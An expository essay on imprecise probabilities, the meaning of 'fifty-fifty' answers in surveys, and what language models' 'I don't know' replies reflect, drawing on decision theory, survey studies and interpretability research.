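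White thinks this is absurd. You know nothing about the rivers, so it seems that you can't learn anything about how the coin landed from the writing on it. You also know in advance that your credence in heads will run from 0 to 1 whichever sentence shows. Under the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*, your credence now should match what you expect it to be later, so it should already run from 0 to 1, but it doesn't.

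Once you see "A is longer", you know the coin landed heads if and only if A is longer. Two claims you know to be equivalent should have the same credence. So either your credence in heads spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1, or your credence in "A is longer" narrows to one half. Narrowing seems wrong too, because a coin toss is no evidence about the length of a river. Someone who gave both claims a credence of one half from the start doesn't have this problem.

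Dilation can also make it worthwhile to avoid free information. Suppose you can buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. Before you look, every function gives the purchase an expected profit of 10 cents. After you look, some functions give it an expected loss of nearly 40 cents, and a cautious person would refuse. If you know that you will refuse after looking, it is worth paying up to 10 cents to have someone cover the coin until you have bought the ticket. This conflicts with the principle that you should never make a final decision before seeing relevant evidence that is free. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* calls this Good's Principle, after the statistician I. J. Good.

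Joyce replies that the writing is relevant. If we again treat the credal set as a committee, a member who is 90% sure that A is longer should become 90% sure of heads on seeing "A is longer", and one who is 90% sure that it isn't should become 90% sure of tails. Neither member makes a mistake. They agreed before the toss because they all knew the coin was fair, and they disagree afterwards because the coin's result is now tied to a question they already disagreed about.

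The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that each member satisfies the Reflection Principle. A member who will give heads 0.9 after one sentence will give it 0.1 after the other, and the average is the original one half. The committee as a whole also ends up in different states. After "A is longer", every member gives heads the same probability as "A is longer", while after the other sentence every member gives it the same probability as "A is not longer". The two states look identical only if we describe them by the range of probabilities for heads.

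In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler (2014) reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They point out that a credence can't dilate if the person knows that the claim is independent of the evidence. In White's case, the probability that the coin lands heads *and* shows "A is longer" is *x*/2. If the two were independent, that probability would be one quarter, so *x* would have to be one half. Anyone who feels sure that the writing is irrelevant is therefore assuming that each river is equally likely to be the longer one, which a defender of ranges denies. In *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, Nielsen and Stewart show that some of Pedersen and Wheeler's more general results are false. The simpler point about independence still holds, because if every function treats the evidence as irrelevant to the claim, learning the evidence doesn't change the probability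 any of them gives the claim.

These replies explain why the credence spreads, but they don't solve I. J. Good's problem of unwanted free evidence. Wheeler (2021), in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, notes that the theory of lower previsions, which generalises Walley's buying prices, avoids the other known oddities of updating imprecise probabilities but not dilation. *Time-Slice Bayesianism as a Potential Solution to the Problem of Dilation* proposes that a person's current credence need not be defined as the result of updating their earlier one. This weakens the argument from Reflection but gives up part of what made the rules for learning attractive.

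### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument against imprecise credences needs only two bets and no new evidence. On the first bet, you lose 10 dollars if river A is longer and win 15 dollars otherwise. On the second, you win 15 dollars if A is longer and lose 10 dollars otherwise. Someone offers you the first bet and, right after you decide whether to take it, the second. You know all this in advance.

| What you accept | Result if A is longer | Result if A is not longer |
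|---|---|---|
| Both bets | +5 | +5 |
| Only the first | −10 | +15 |
| Only the second | +15 | −10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If your credence that A is longer is a single number *p*, the first bet has an expected value of 15 − 25*p* dollars, which is positive when *p* is below 0.6. The second has an expected value of 25*p* − 10, which is positive when *p* is above 0.4. Every number is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so you will accept at least one bet, and with a credence of one half you will accept both.

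With a vacuous credence, the expected value of each bet ranges from −10 to 15 dollars, so nothing seems to require you to accept the first bet or, a moment later, the second. But if you refuse both, you get nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed you 5 dollars. Elga thinks that no rational person who knows both bets are coming would refuse both, though someone confident about the rivers may prefer to accept just one. He concludes that rational credences are always single numbers.

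Refusing may also seem sensible because whoever offers the bets might know something about the rivers. *Shady gambles* (2008), a blog post about a similar pair of bets, removes this suspicion by letting a fair coin choose which bet you get. Whatever value *p* has, the average of 15 − 25*p* and 25*p* − 10 is 2.50 dollars, so playing has a positive expected value under every function in your set. Yet once the coin has picked a bet, that bet's expected value again ranges from −10 to 15 dollars, and you may want to back out whichever bet it is. As with the painted coin, you can see in advance that you will lose a clear opinion however the coin lands.

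### Rules for choosing with a range

Whether a person with a wide range refuses both bets depends on their decision rule. One such rule is maximin applied to expected values instead of inaccuracy. The person finds the lowest expected value that any function in the set gives each option, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. A person who applies this rule to each bet separately refuses both, because each bet has a lowest expected value of −10 and refusing has a value of 0.

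Maximin gives a better result if you think ahead. If you have accepted the first bet, accepting the second guarantees 5 dollars, while refusing it could lose you 10, so you accept. If you have refused the first bet, you also refuse the second and get nothing. Accepting the first bet therefore leads to 5 dollars and refusing it leads to 0, so you accept both. Elga's paper had claimed that no plausible rule for imprecise credences rules out refusing both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga hadn't established this. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, corrects his treatment of a maximin rule from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin.

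The drawback of maximin is again extreme caution, at least for bets offered on their own. With a vacuous credence about the rivers, you wouldn't risk one dollar on A to win a million. A narrower range makes the rule less cautious, but then someone has to justify the endpoints. Someone who follows maximin would also pay to avoid seeing the painted coin.

Other rules are more permissive. Under *maximality*, as *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* explains, you prefer one option to another only if every function gives it a higher expected value, and you may choose any option unless you prefer another to it. A stricter rule, which Levi defended, allows only options that are best according to at least one function. Suppose you can choose between a dollar if A is longer, a dollar if A isn't longer, and 40 cents for certain. Every function gives at least one of the two bets an expected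 value of 50 cents or more, so Levi's rule excludes the 40 cents. Maximality allows it, because neither bet is worth more than 40 cents according to *every* function.

Both permissive rules let you refuse Elga's first bet and then his second. Refusing the first is best under a function that gives "A is longer" 0.9, and refusing the second is best under one that gives it 0.1, but no single function makes both refusals best. The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think a rule may still permit both. On their view, each refusal is reasonable, even though accepting both bets would have been better. That is hard to accept if the person knew about both bets from the start, since they could have had 5 dollars without forming any opinion about the rivers.

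You can avoid this loss by planning ahead. Before the first bet, you compare the four rows of the table. Accepting both bets beats accepting neither by 5 dollars under every function, so you rule out accepting neither and stick to that decision. If you refuse the first bet, you must then accept the second.

Elga's objection concerns the choice you face after refusing the first bet, between the second bet and nothing. Someone who was never offered the first bet could face the same choice with the same opinions about the rivers, and a permissive rule would let them refuse. Elga asks why an expired offer should require you to accept. A planner has to reply that past choices can matter even when they change neither a person's beliefs nor the possible payoffs.

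That answer has some support, because the problem also arises without probabilities. Suppose you can't decide between a job in Oslo and a job in Lima, and adding a 1,000-dollar bonus to the Oslo job doesn't settle it. You could then trade the Oslo job and its bonus for the Lima job, and later trade the Lima job for the Oslo job without the bonus. Each trade seems permissible, but together they cost you 1,000 dollars. Bradley and Steele note that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong.

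The philosopher Sarah Moss compares Elga's case to a moral dilemma to explain why intuitions about it conflict. Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud propose other decision theories for imprecise credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley has argued that all three proposals have difficulty with a version of Ellsberg's urn. The usual choices in Ellsberg's problem were part of the original case for ranges. The encyclopedia also separates the question of how to choose from that of what to believe, since a range might describe a person's beliefs correctly even if every decision rule had serious drawbacks.

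### What indifference costs in bets

A person who follows the principle of indifference can lose money in a different way, because their prices depend on how the question is divided. In Vallinder's example, an urn holds marbles of unknown colours. The principle gives a credence of 1/2 that a randomly drawn marble is black if the partition is "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if the partition is the eleven basic colour terms of English.

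Suppose a dealer asks this person whether the next marble will be black and offers a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. The ticket seems worth 50 cents, so the person buys it for 45. The dealer then lists the eleven colours and asks which one the marble will be. The ticket now seems worth about 9 cents, so the person sells it back for 10. They have lost 35 cents, whatever colour the marble is.

They can avoid the loss by keeping to one partition. But if the evidence favours neither partition, their price depends on which question the dealer happened to ask first. This resembles the planner's problem in Elga's case, where an expired offer determines what the person may do next. The choice of partition also continues to affect the price while evidence is scarce. After one red marble in six draws, a dollar ticket on red is worth 25 cents under Laplace's rule with two categories and about 12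 cents with eleven.

The dealer's trick doesn't work on a person with Walley's credal set. At the start they pay nothing for a ticket on black, and after the six draws their buying price for a ticket on red is 12.5 cents under either description. They also turn down bets that most people would consider good. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that imprecise credences do better overall than single ones at avoiding sure losses, learning from evidence and ignoring irrelevant differences in presentation, and that belief inertia doesn't affect a large class of them.

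How much this advantage matters depends on the question. For the marbles, any partition is hard to justify, and under indifference a person's betting prices depend on how the bag is described. For the rivers, swapping the names gives a reason to treat "A is longer" and "B is longer" alike. Someone with a credence of one half in each can learn from the first report, accept both of Elga's bets, and keep the same credence in heads after looking at the painted coin.

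## What people mean by "fifty-fifty" and "don't know"

In everyday English, "fifty-fifty" can mean that two outcomes are equally likely, or it can mean "I have no idea". Scientific American's *The Problem with Failing to Admit We Don't Know* describes a demonstration in which people are asked for the chance that a coin comes up heads. They say "50–50" before the flip, again but more grudgingly when the coin has landed out of sight, and once more after the person holding it has looked. The answer is right each time, since they have learned nothing that favors either side. Their reluctance suggests that they notice a difference that isn't reflected in their answer.

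This ambiguity matters to economists and health researchers. They regularly ask people to estimate, from 0 to 100, their chance of falling ill, making money on shares or living another ten years, and suspiciously many people answer 50.

### Too many fifties

The excess of 50s is easiest to see for unlikely events. Hardly any woman has reason to think she has a 50% chance of dying of breast cancer, yet surveys that ask such questions find a bump at 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the bump to open questions, which let people answer with any number. In two studies, it vanished when respondents saw a scale marked with the possible answers. They propose that an open question leads some people to think of the phrase "fifty-fifty", meaning that they have no idea, and so to answer "50".

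The scale's effect on these people's answers is less clear. It might help them report an opinion they already had. Or it might lead people with no opinion to choose a different answer, in which case the bump would disappear without the answers becoming any more informative.

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, studied a large sample of adolescents and adults. Children, less educated adults and people less comfortable with numbers were more likely to say 50. People also said 50 more often about events they felt they had little control over. They said it less often when asked what percentage of a population would suffer some harm than when asked how likely the harm was to happen to one person.

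A similar bump appears when people interpret someone else's forecast. NATO's standard for intelligence reports defines "likely" as 60% to 90%, "unlikely" as 10% to 40% and "even chance" as 40% to 60%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people an analyst's forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Some read that this was "likely" or "unlikely", some read only the matching numerical range, and some read both. They then used a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate the probability the analyst had in mind.

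People who saw numbers stayed closer to the NATO definitions and were less likely to answer 50 than people who saw only words. Adding words to the numbers made no improvement. Since 50 is outside both ranges, an answer of 50 probably reflects doubt about what the analyst meant. But the forecast was about "half" of the civilians, which may have suggested 50 to some of the people who read only words, since they saw no other proportion. The excess of 50s also appeared with a slider, so a visible scale doesn't always remove it.

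A few misplaced 50s can badly distort an average. Suppose 80 out of 100 people put their chance of getting some disease at 5% and the other 20 say 50. The average is 14%, nearly three times what most of them believe. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, propose two ways to correct data from open questions. Both estimate how many people would have said 50 on an explicit scale and redistribute the excess 50s. If only 8 of the 20 would have said 50, and we give the other 12 the same 5% as everyone else, the average falls to 8.6%. The researchers checked the procedures on their own data and then applied them to experts' judgements about groundwater pollution, so they didn't think the problem was limited to laypeople.

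The corrected average may describe the population better, but the correction assigns a credence to twelve people who may not have one. If they have no idea, it would be more accurate to leave them out and report how many there were.

### Asking people what they meant

A more direct method is to ask a follow-up question about the number, which researchers can also do with a language model. In a pilot study of participants in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans aged 50 and over, about two thirds of those who had answered 50 admitted that they didn't know the chances. People who said 30 or 80 might have admitted the same thing, so this doesn't show that 50 is a stronger sign of ignorance than other answers.

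Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, therefore asked everyone the follow-up question. They asked 1,020 Dutch respondents to estimate their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether the number was a good estimate, or whether they had no idea or thought no one could know. People who said 50 were more likely than others to say they didn't know. Respondents with less education or weaker numeracy answered 50 more often, and their greater tendency to mean "don't know" by it accounted for the difference.

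The researchers also checked the numbers against facts that should affect survival: age, illnesses and visits to specialists. Numbers that people explained as "don't know" correlated less strongly with these facts than numbers they called good estimates. This is evidence that the people who admitted not knowing weren't just being modest.

"I have no idea" and "no one can know" are different answers. A person who has no idea may only need to look up the chances, whereas "no one can know" is a claim about the subject that even an economist who has studied share prices for decades might make. Chin, VanEpps and colleagues (2024), in *How Should I Know?*, cite two national surveys in which more than half of Americans gave one of these two explanations for their stock market forecasts. Some of these respondents probably had a well-informed view that markets are unpredictable.

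The 2008 round of the Health and Retirement Study used a narrower follow-up. If someone gave a 50% chance that shares would rise, the interviewer asked whether they thought a rise and a fall were about equally likely or whether they were just unsure about the chances. Analysts then dropped the people who were unsure. In *What can we learn from the fifties?*, Gouret (2015) objects that analysts who do this still take every other number at face value. A person who says 40 because they have no idea never gets the follow-up question, so their answer stays in the data.

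### The rounding explanation

Many 50s may just be the result of rounding. Hardly anyone tells an interviewer that their chance of something is 46%. Someone who believes it is 46% but rounds to the nearest ten will say 50, even though they have a definite opinion.

Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, tried to measure how many answers of 50 can be explained by rounding. They used up to seven waves of answers from 14,584 participants in the Health and Retirement Study. In their statistical model, a respondent declines to answer, says 50 to express complete uncertainty, or reports a real credence, rounded to a multiple of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50.

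The model separates the two sorts of 50 using answers elsewhere on the scale. Someone who rounds to the nearest 50 says 50 for any credence between 25% and 75%, 0 for anything lower, and 100 for anything higher. So if rounding produces a lot of 50s, it should produce a lot of 0s and 100s too. The researchers found this pattern for three questions, about receiving an inheritance, leaving one of at least $10,000, and working full-time after age 62. Rounding explained almost all the 50s on those questions. The exception was a question about the chance that poor health would limit the respondent's work within ten years. It drew many 50s but few 0s and 100s, so many of those 50s probably expressed complete uncertainty.

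This is good evidence that we shouldn't treat every 50 as a sign of ignorance. Still, a person who says 50 for everything between 25% and 75% tells us little, and Kleinjans and van Soest note that people may round because they are uncertain. The model also assumes that only a 50 can express ignorance, and that someone who says 40 has a credence within five points of it. Gouret criticises this assumption in particular.

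Hudomiet and Willis (2013) give another explanation in *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data*, which also covers answers of 0 and 100. They suppose that people have a probability distribution over the possible chances, like the beta distributions for the coin of unknown bias, and answer with whichever of 0, 50 and 100 is closest to its peak. Someone whose beliefs follow Beta(1, 3) has an average probability of 25%, but would answer 0 because the distribution peaks there. If this is right, someone who answers 0 may still be very uncertain.

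### Letting people answer with a range

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, tested both ideas in a module they added to the 2016 Health and Retirement Study. They analysed answers from 1,255 people without dementia about their chance of developing it. After someone gave a number, the interviewer asked whether it was exact or they had rounded or approximated. People who had rounded could then give an unrounded number or, if they were uncertain about the chances, a range.

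In the end, 46.5% of respondents gave a range, including 6.5% who did so before anyone suggested it. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, but about a tenth of the ranges covered 80 points or more.

| First answer | Said it was exact | Gave an unrounded number | Gave a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 8.3% | 15.5% |
| 50 | 27.9% | 23.6% | 47.6% |
| Anything else | 27.1% | 13.2% | 53.9% |

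People who answered 50 gave ranges no more often than others, and their ranges were no wider. If 50 were mainly a way of saying "no idea", at least one of these should have been different. (The last row includes people who offered a range unprompted, which raises its final figure somewhat.) Nearly three quarters of the people who answered 0 called their answer exact, which is a problem for Hudomiet and Willis. Too few people answered 100 to analyse separately.

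The answers of 0 also weaken the rounding explanation a little. Kleinjans and van Soest's model treats many 0s as a sign of heavy rounding, but a person with no living relatives who reports a 0 chance of an inheritance isn't rounding. The model allows for unrounded 0s, but it has to estimate how many there are from an assumed distribution of credences.

The widths of the ranges may be unreliable, since some people may have copied the examples in the question. Those examples were "less than 20 percent," "between 30 and 40 percent" and "greater than 80 percent", which are 20, 10 and 20 points wide. Among people who started with a single number and then gave a range, 61% gave one that was exactly 10 or 20 points wide. About 30% of the people with ranges gave one that didn't include their own first answer, so they had either thought again or were making up both answers on the spot.

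### Checking a fifty against other answers

Gouret's method doesn't depend on people knowing or admitting what they meant. He used an American survey from 1999 to 2001 that asked about investing $1,000 in a mutual fund. Respondents first gave the lowest and highest values the investment might have after a year. The interviewer then asked them the chance that it would be worth more than each of four amounts.

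Suppose someone says that the investment will be worth between 600 and 1,100 dollars. The survey then asks for the chance that it will be worth more than 500. By their own account this is almost certain, so an answer of 50% makes no sense. For 70% of respondents, the first amount the survey asked about was no higher than the minimum they had just given, so their answer could be checked against their range without strong assumptions about how they spread their credence within it.

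Gouret concludes that at least 65% of the answers of 50 were uninformative. But at least 30% of the uninformative answers he found were not 50s. These were mostly other multiples of five or ten, which an analyst would normally accept as real opinions.

This is the strongest evidence that many 50s are empty, because it relies on contradictions rather than on people's descriptions of themselves. But it doesn't show why the answers are empty. A respondent who knew a lot about shares but had stopped paying attention would look the same as one who knew nothing. Some people may also have trouble with probability itself. In *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*, a study of data from India, answers again pile up at one half, and on average a quarter of respondents gave themselves a better chance of surviving a longer period than a shorter one.

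Chin and his co-authors found that uncertain people don't always move towards 50. In 12 monthly waves, they randomly asked people for either the chance that American share prices would be higher or the chance that they would be lower. The two chances should add up to about 100%, since prices almost never end up exactly where they started. This would still hold if unsure people simply said 50. But answers to both questions were too low, and the chance of a rise implied by the two wordings differed by more than 10 percentage points in every wave. In a separate experiment, the gap was smaller among people whose confidence the researchers had raised.

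A defender of imprecise credences might use them to explain this pattern. Someone whose credence in a rise ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 has a lower probability of 0.3 for a rise and 0.3 for a fall. If they answered each question with the lower probability, their answers would add up to only 60%. The experiments weren't designed to test this, and people may just be reluctant to give a high number for anything they feel unsure about.

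### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the follow-up questions, which measured different things. In their Dutch survey, Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked whether people had a good basis for their number. In their American survey, Giustinelli and her colleagues asked whether the number was exact. Someone who knows nothing about dementia and follows the principle of indifference would say 50 and call it exact. Giustinelli and her colleagues would count this as a precise probability, but Bruine de Bruin and Carman would probably have recorded it as not knowing. Conversely, a doctor who has read the research and puts her own risk between 20% and 30% has good grounds for her answer but no exact number.

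The studies also measured the 50s differently. Gouret counted how many were empty, while the dementia survey tested whether they were less precise than other answers. Half of the people who say 50 could be very unsure, and so could half of those who say 30. In that case, the usual practice of distrusting the 50s and trusting every other answer would be a mistake.

The subject of the question also matters. Healthy people have no tool for finding out their own risk of dementia, so it isn't surprising that their answers were imprecise across the whole scale. Many people have a rough idea that the risk of dying from breast cancer is low, and those without one stand out because they answer 50. The finding about control may also help explain why health was the exception in Kleinjans and van Soest's study, since people can do more about when they retire than about whether they get ill. Inheritance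 doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, because nobody has much control over receiving one either, though most people know whether they have a relative with money to leave.

An answer of 50 is therefore fairly good evidence that someone has no opinion when it answers an open-ended question about something improbable, especially if the person struggles with numbers. When the question is, for example, whether someone will work past 62, a 50 is more likely to be a rounded credence.

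### "Don't know" as an answer

Letting people say "don't know" seems the simplest solution, but surveys of probabilities often discourage it. In the dementia module, interviewers recorded a "don't know" only if the respondent insisted, and in Kleinjans and van Soest's data only 1% to 4% of people declined to answer each question. The researchers suggest that people may prefer to say "fifty-fifty" because it is more socially acceptable than admitting ignorance. If so, some of the excess answers of 50 mean "don't know".

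People will give opinions they don't have if a survey makes it awkward not to. In an American experiment, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people for their views on a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one, which let people without an opinion say so.

But "don't know" also attracts people who could have answered. Kleinjans and van Soest point out that to answer a question about retirement, a respondent has to decide what counts as full-time work, recall their employer's rules, and turn all this into a number. Someone may have every relevant fact without having put them together, and "don't know" lets them skip that effort. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and his colleagues found signs of this in a series of survey experiments. Less educated people and people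 who put little effort into their answers were the most likely to choose "no opinion", and people chose it more often on questions late in the interview. If the extra answers people gave when the option was left out had been invented, leaving it out should have made answers less consistent over time, but it didn't.

These findings are compatible, because nobody can have a real opinion about a law that doesn't exist, whereas most people can work out a view on familiar political questions if they try. The two kinds of "don't know" therefore call for different treatment. Encouraging someone to think about their retirement may produce a useful estimate. If they are asked to compare two rivers they have never heard of, encouragement will produce a number, quite possibly 50, that isn't based on any knowledge of the rivers.

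An interviewer often can't tell which kind of "don't know" a person means, so Giustinelli and her colleagues asked people who gave that answer whether they felt uncertain about the chances or meant something else. Those who felt uncertain could then give a range. A person who replies "between 30 and 40 percent" had an opinion, or could at least form one, but didn't have a single number. A person who still can't give a range may have no credence, or may just be tired of the questions.

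## What a language model's "I don't know" expresses

Researchers can ask a language model what it meant by "I don't know", as a survey interviewer can ask a person, but the model's explanation comes from the same training as its first reply and may be no more informative. They can also compare the reply with the model's other behaviour. If they have access to the model's internal activity, they can alter it and see whether the reply changes.

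### Six readings of an abstention

Suppose someone asks a model whether river A is longer than river B, and it replies "I don't know". The reply could reflect any of the following:

- An even split. The model should then say "I don't know" about the next toss of a fair coin as well, and a slight hint should be enough to make it favour one river.
- A vacuous credence. The model should give 50% for the coin but no single figure for the rivers. It should refuse both sides of an even bet on the rivers and stay undecided after the hint.
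- Suspended judgement, which Friedman treats as an attitude in its own right. Whether the model abstains should depend on how much relevant evidence it has, and not on how probable the claim is.
- Confidence below the level the model needs before it answers. The model should have a best guess, give it when it has to, and be right more often than chance. It should also abstain less when mistakes cost less.
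- A claim that nobody knows. This makes sense for the question of whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but not for the rivers, which are in an atlas. A model that means this should tell the user not to bother looking.
- A learned phrase that tracks no inner state. Abstention should depend on the wording or subject of the question, and changing the model's internal confidence should make no difference.

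Some of these are compatible. A required level of confidence is a rule for turning a state of belief into a reply, and it doesn't specify what that state is. If the rule requires 75% confidence, a model with an even split on the rivers would say "I don't know". So would a model with a range from 0 to 1, if the whole range has to reach 75%.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

The most direct evidence for a required level of confidence comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). The researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to pick an option, and the researchers recorded the token probability of that choice. They used a separate set of questions to rescale this probability to match how often the model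 was right. Then they asked the same 1,000 questions again with a fifth option for abstaining.

GPT-4o chose the fifth option, to abstain, 56.6% of the time. It abstained more often on questions where its confidence had been low, and at a confidence of about 77% it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Ten more points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The difficulty of the question, how well retrieved documents matched it, and its subject and wording each affected abstention roughly a tenth as much as confidence did.

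That is hard to explain if "I don't know" tracks no inner state. But confidence leaves much of the model's abstention unexplained. Confidence alone scored 0.11 on a scale where 0 means predicting the same abstention rate for every question and 1 means perfect prediction.

GPT-4o also abstained on many questions it could answer correctly. It answered 63.7% of all the questions correctly when it had to choose, and 30.0% of them when it could abstain. If the option to abstain didn't otherwise change its choices, its forced answers were right on about 60% of the questions it declined, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of this success may come from eliminating implausible options, such as "Golden Gate" as the recipient of an engineering award in 2010. Even so, neither an even split nor a vacuous credence over the options can explain a success rate this high, because either would leave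 the model with no best guess.

The instructions make the result harder to interpret. The researchers warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and added "It's better to be safe than sorry". Choosing the fifth option could therefore mean "none of these is right", and the instructions prompted some of the caution. Given the same instructions, the four models abstained on between 27% and 82% of the questions. A fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on so few (4%) that the researchers left it out of the analysis.

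To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity over 25 questions where it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 questions where that preference was slight. Without intervention, the model abstained on 28.2% of new questions. Adding the difference to its activity cut this rate to as little as 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to as much as 66.5%.

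So abstention depends on something inside the model that researchers can increase or decrease, but it is less clear that this is confidence. The researchers chose the two groups of questions by the gap between the best answer and abstaining, so the difference may partly be a tendency to pick the fifth option. In their statistical analysis, a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering accounts for about two thirds of the effect. But their measure of that shift includes the probability of the fifth option, which is very close to what they were trying to explain.

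The abstentions were also a poor guide to what Gemma knew. From the strongest intervention in one direction to the strongest in the other, the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. It must therefore have got about half of the additional questions it answered right.

In the last phase, the researchers told the models how confident they had to be before answering. GPT-4o abstained more often as the required level rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any required level below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a level of about 46%. Gemma hardly reacted to these instructions until the level reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest level. Abstention therefore depends on confidence,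 but also a good deal on the wording of the prompt.

In Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence without knowing that they could later withdraw the answer. They then saw their answer again and either kept it or replaced it with "I don't know". When four models rated their confidence in words, a correct answer got a higher rating than an incorrect one only about 53% to 65% of the time, where 50% is chance. The ratings were better at separating kept answers from withdrawn ones, by a median of 13 percentage points. Four models that reason before answering showed a similar pattern.

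A simple threshold could produce this result. If a model withdraws every answer it rated below some level, its ratings will predict withdrawal perfectly, even if they predict the truth badly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted withdrawal but barely predicted correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly expresses a readiness to stand behind an answer. In that case "40% confident" and "I don't know" may express the same readiness, and neither has to be a credence. But stated confidence could predict correctness poorly and still express a credence, just as an overconfident person still has beliefs.

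A model's confidence can also depend on different things in different subjects. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict, before answering, whether they would get factual multiple-choice questions right. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. In other domains, they tracked how strongly a model's answers concentrated on one option. If a model abstained when this concentration was low, its abstention would come close to expressing an even split, since concentration is lowest when answers are spread evenly. But a model that always picks the river named first would seem confident by this measure, because it gives the same answer every time it is asked a given question.

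### Recognising a name

The DeepMind experiments supplied the possible answers, but when a question is open-ended and concerns an unfamiliar name, a model may abstain without comparing any answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku handles one such name, Michael Batkin. When the researchers gave the model only the start of a sentence about which sport he plays, it completed the sentence with pickleball. When they asked the question as a user would, it replied with an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him.

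The researchers looked for *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. One group, labelled "can't answer", seems to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something. If the question is about Michael Jordan, his name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin doesn't suppress that group, so the model apologises. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited those features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

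Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found patterns of activity that distinguish people and things a model can recall facts about from those it can't. By strengthening these patterns, they could make a model refuse questions it could have answered, or invent facts about things it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

This mechanism doesn't fit the credence-based readings very well, because nothing in it suggests that the model gives each sport a small probability and declines to answer because none is high enough. It doesn't fit suspended judgement in Friedman's sense either, because a default reply doesn't require a verdict of "undecided". The apology still carries some information, since it depends on whether the model recognises the name.

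A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Several of the features for known names and answers were weakly active for Karpathy, and inhibiting them enough made the model refuse. In its reply about Batson, the model also mentioned its own lack of "reliable information", which is different from saying that nobody knows.

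If models handle the names of rivers as they handle the names of people, a model asked which of two obscure rivers is longer would give its default reply, "I don't know." A question about a fair coin contains no unfamiliar name, so the model could answer "50%." A defender of imprecise credences would recommend both answers, but the model could give them without representing a range of probabilities. If asked about two famous rivers whose lengths it had never learned, it might just pick one.

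This account has gaps. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be very strong compared with the model's normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Recognition may come in degrees and have to reach a certain level, which would make it a kind of confidence. But the DeepMind study used different models and a different type of question, so the two groups may have found separate mechanisms.

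### How models read and use words of uncertainty

Models often express doubt with a word such as "possible" or "likely" instead of abstaining or giving a number. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions. The models ranged from small ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The expressions were "impossible", "improbable", "possible", "even chance", "probable", "almost certain" and "certain", plus "likely" and "unlikely" with and without "very". They compared the averages with a summary of 20 earlier studies of people.

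The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. They also gave nearly the same numbers as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give higher numbers for the rest. The gap was by far the largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also disagreed with each other most about "possible".

The agreement on "even chance" isn't very informative, because the instructions had already described 50 as "a coin flip". For "possible", some people give a number near 0 and others a number near 50. Taken literally, the word excludes only a probability of zero, so an answer of 50 may work like the 50s in surveys, as a middle number for someone who has been told almost nothing. The mention of a coin flip may also have encouraged that answer. When the researchers also asked for an explanation, several of the strongest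 models gave much more varied numbers for "possible", although their numbers for nearly every other expression hardly varied. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes gave 50 even for "impossible", explaining that it had no additional context.

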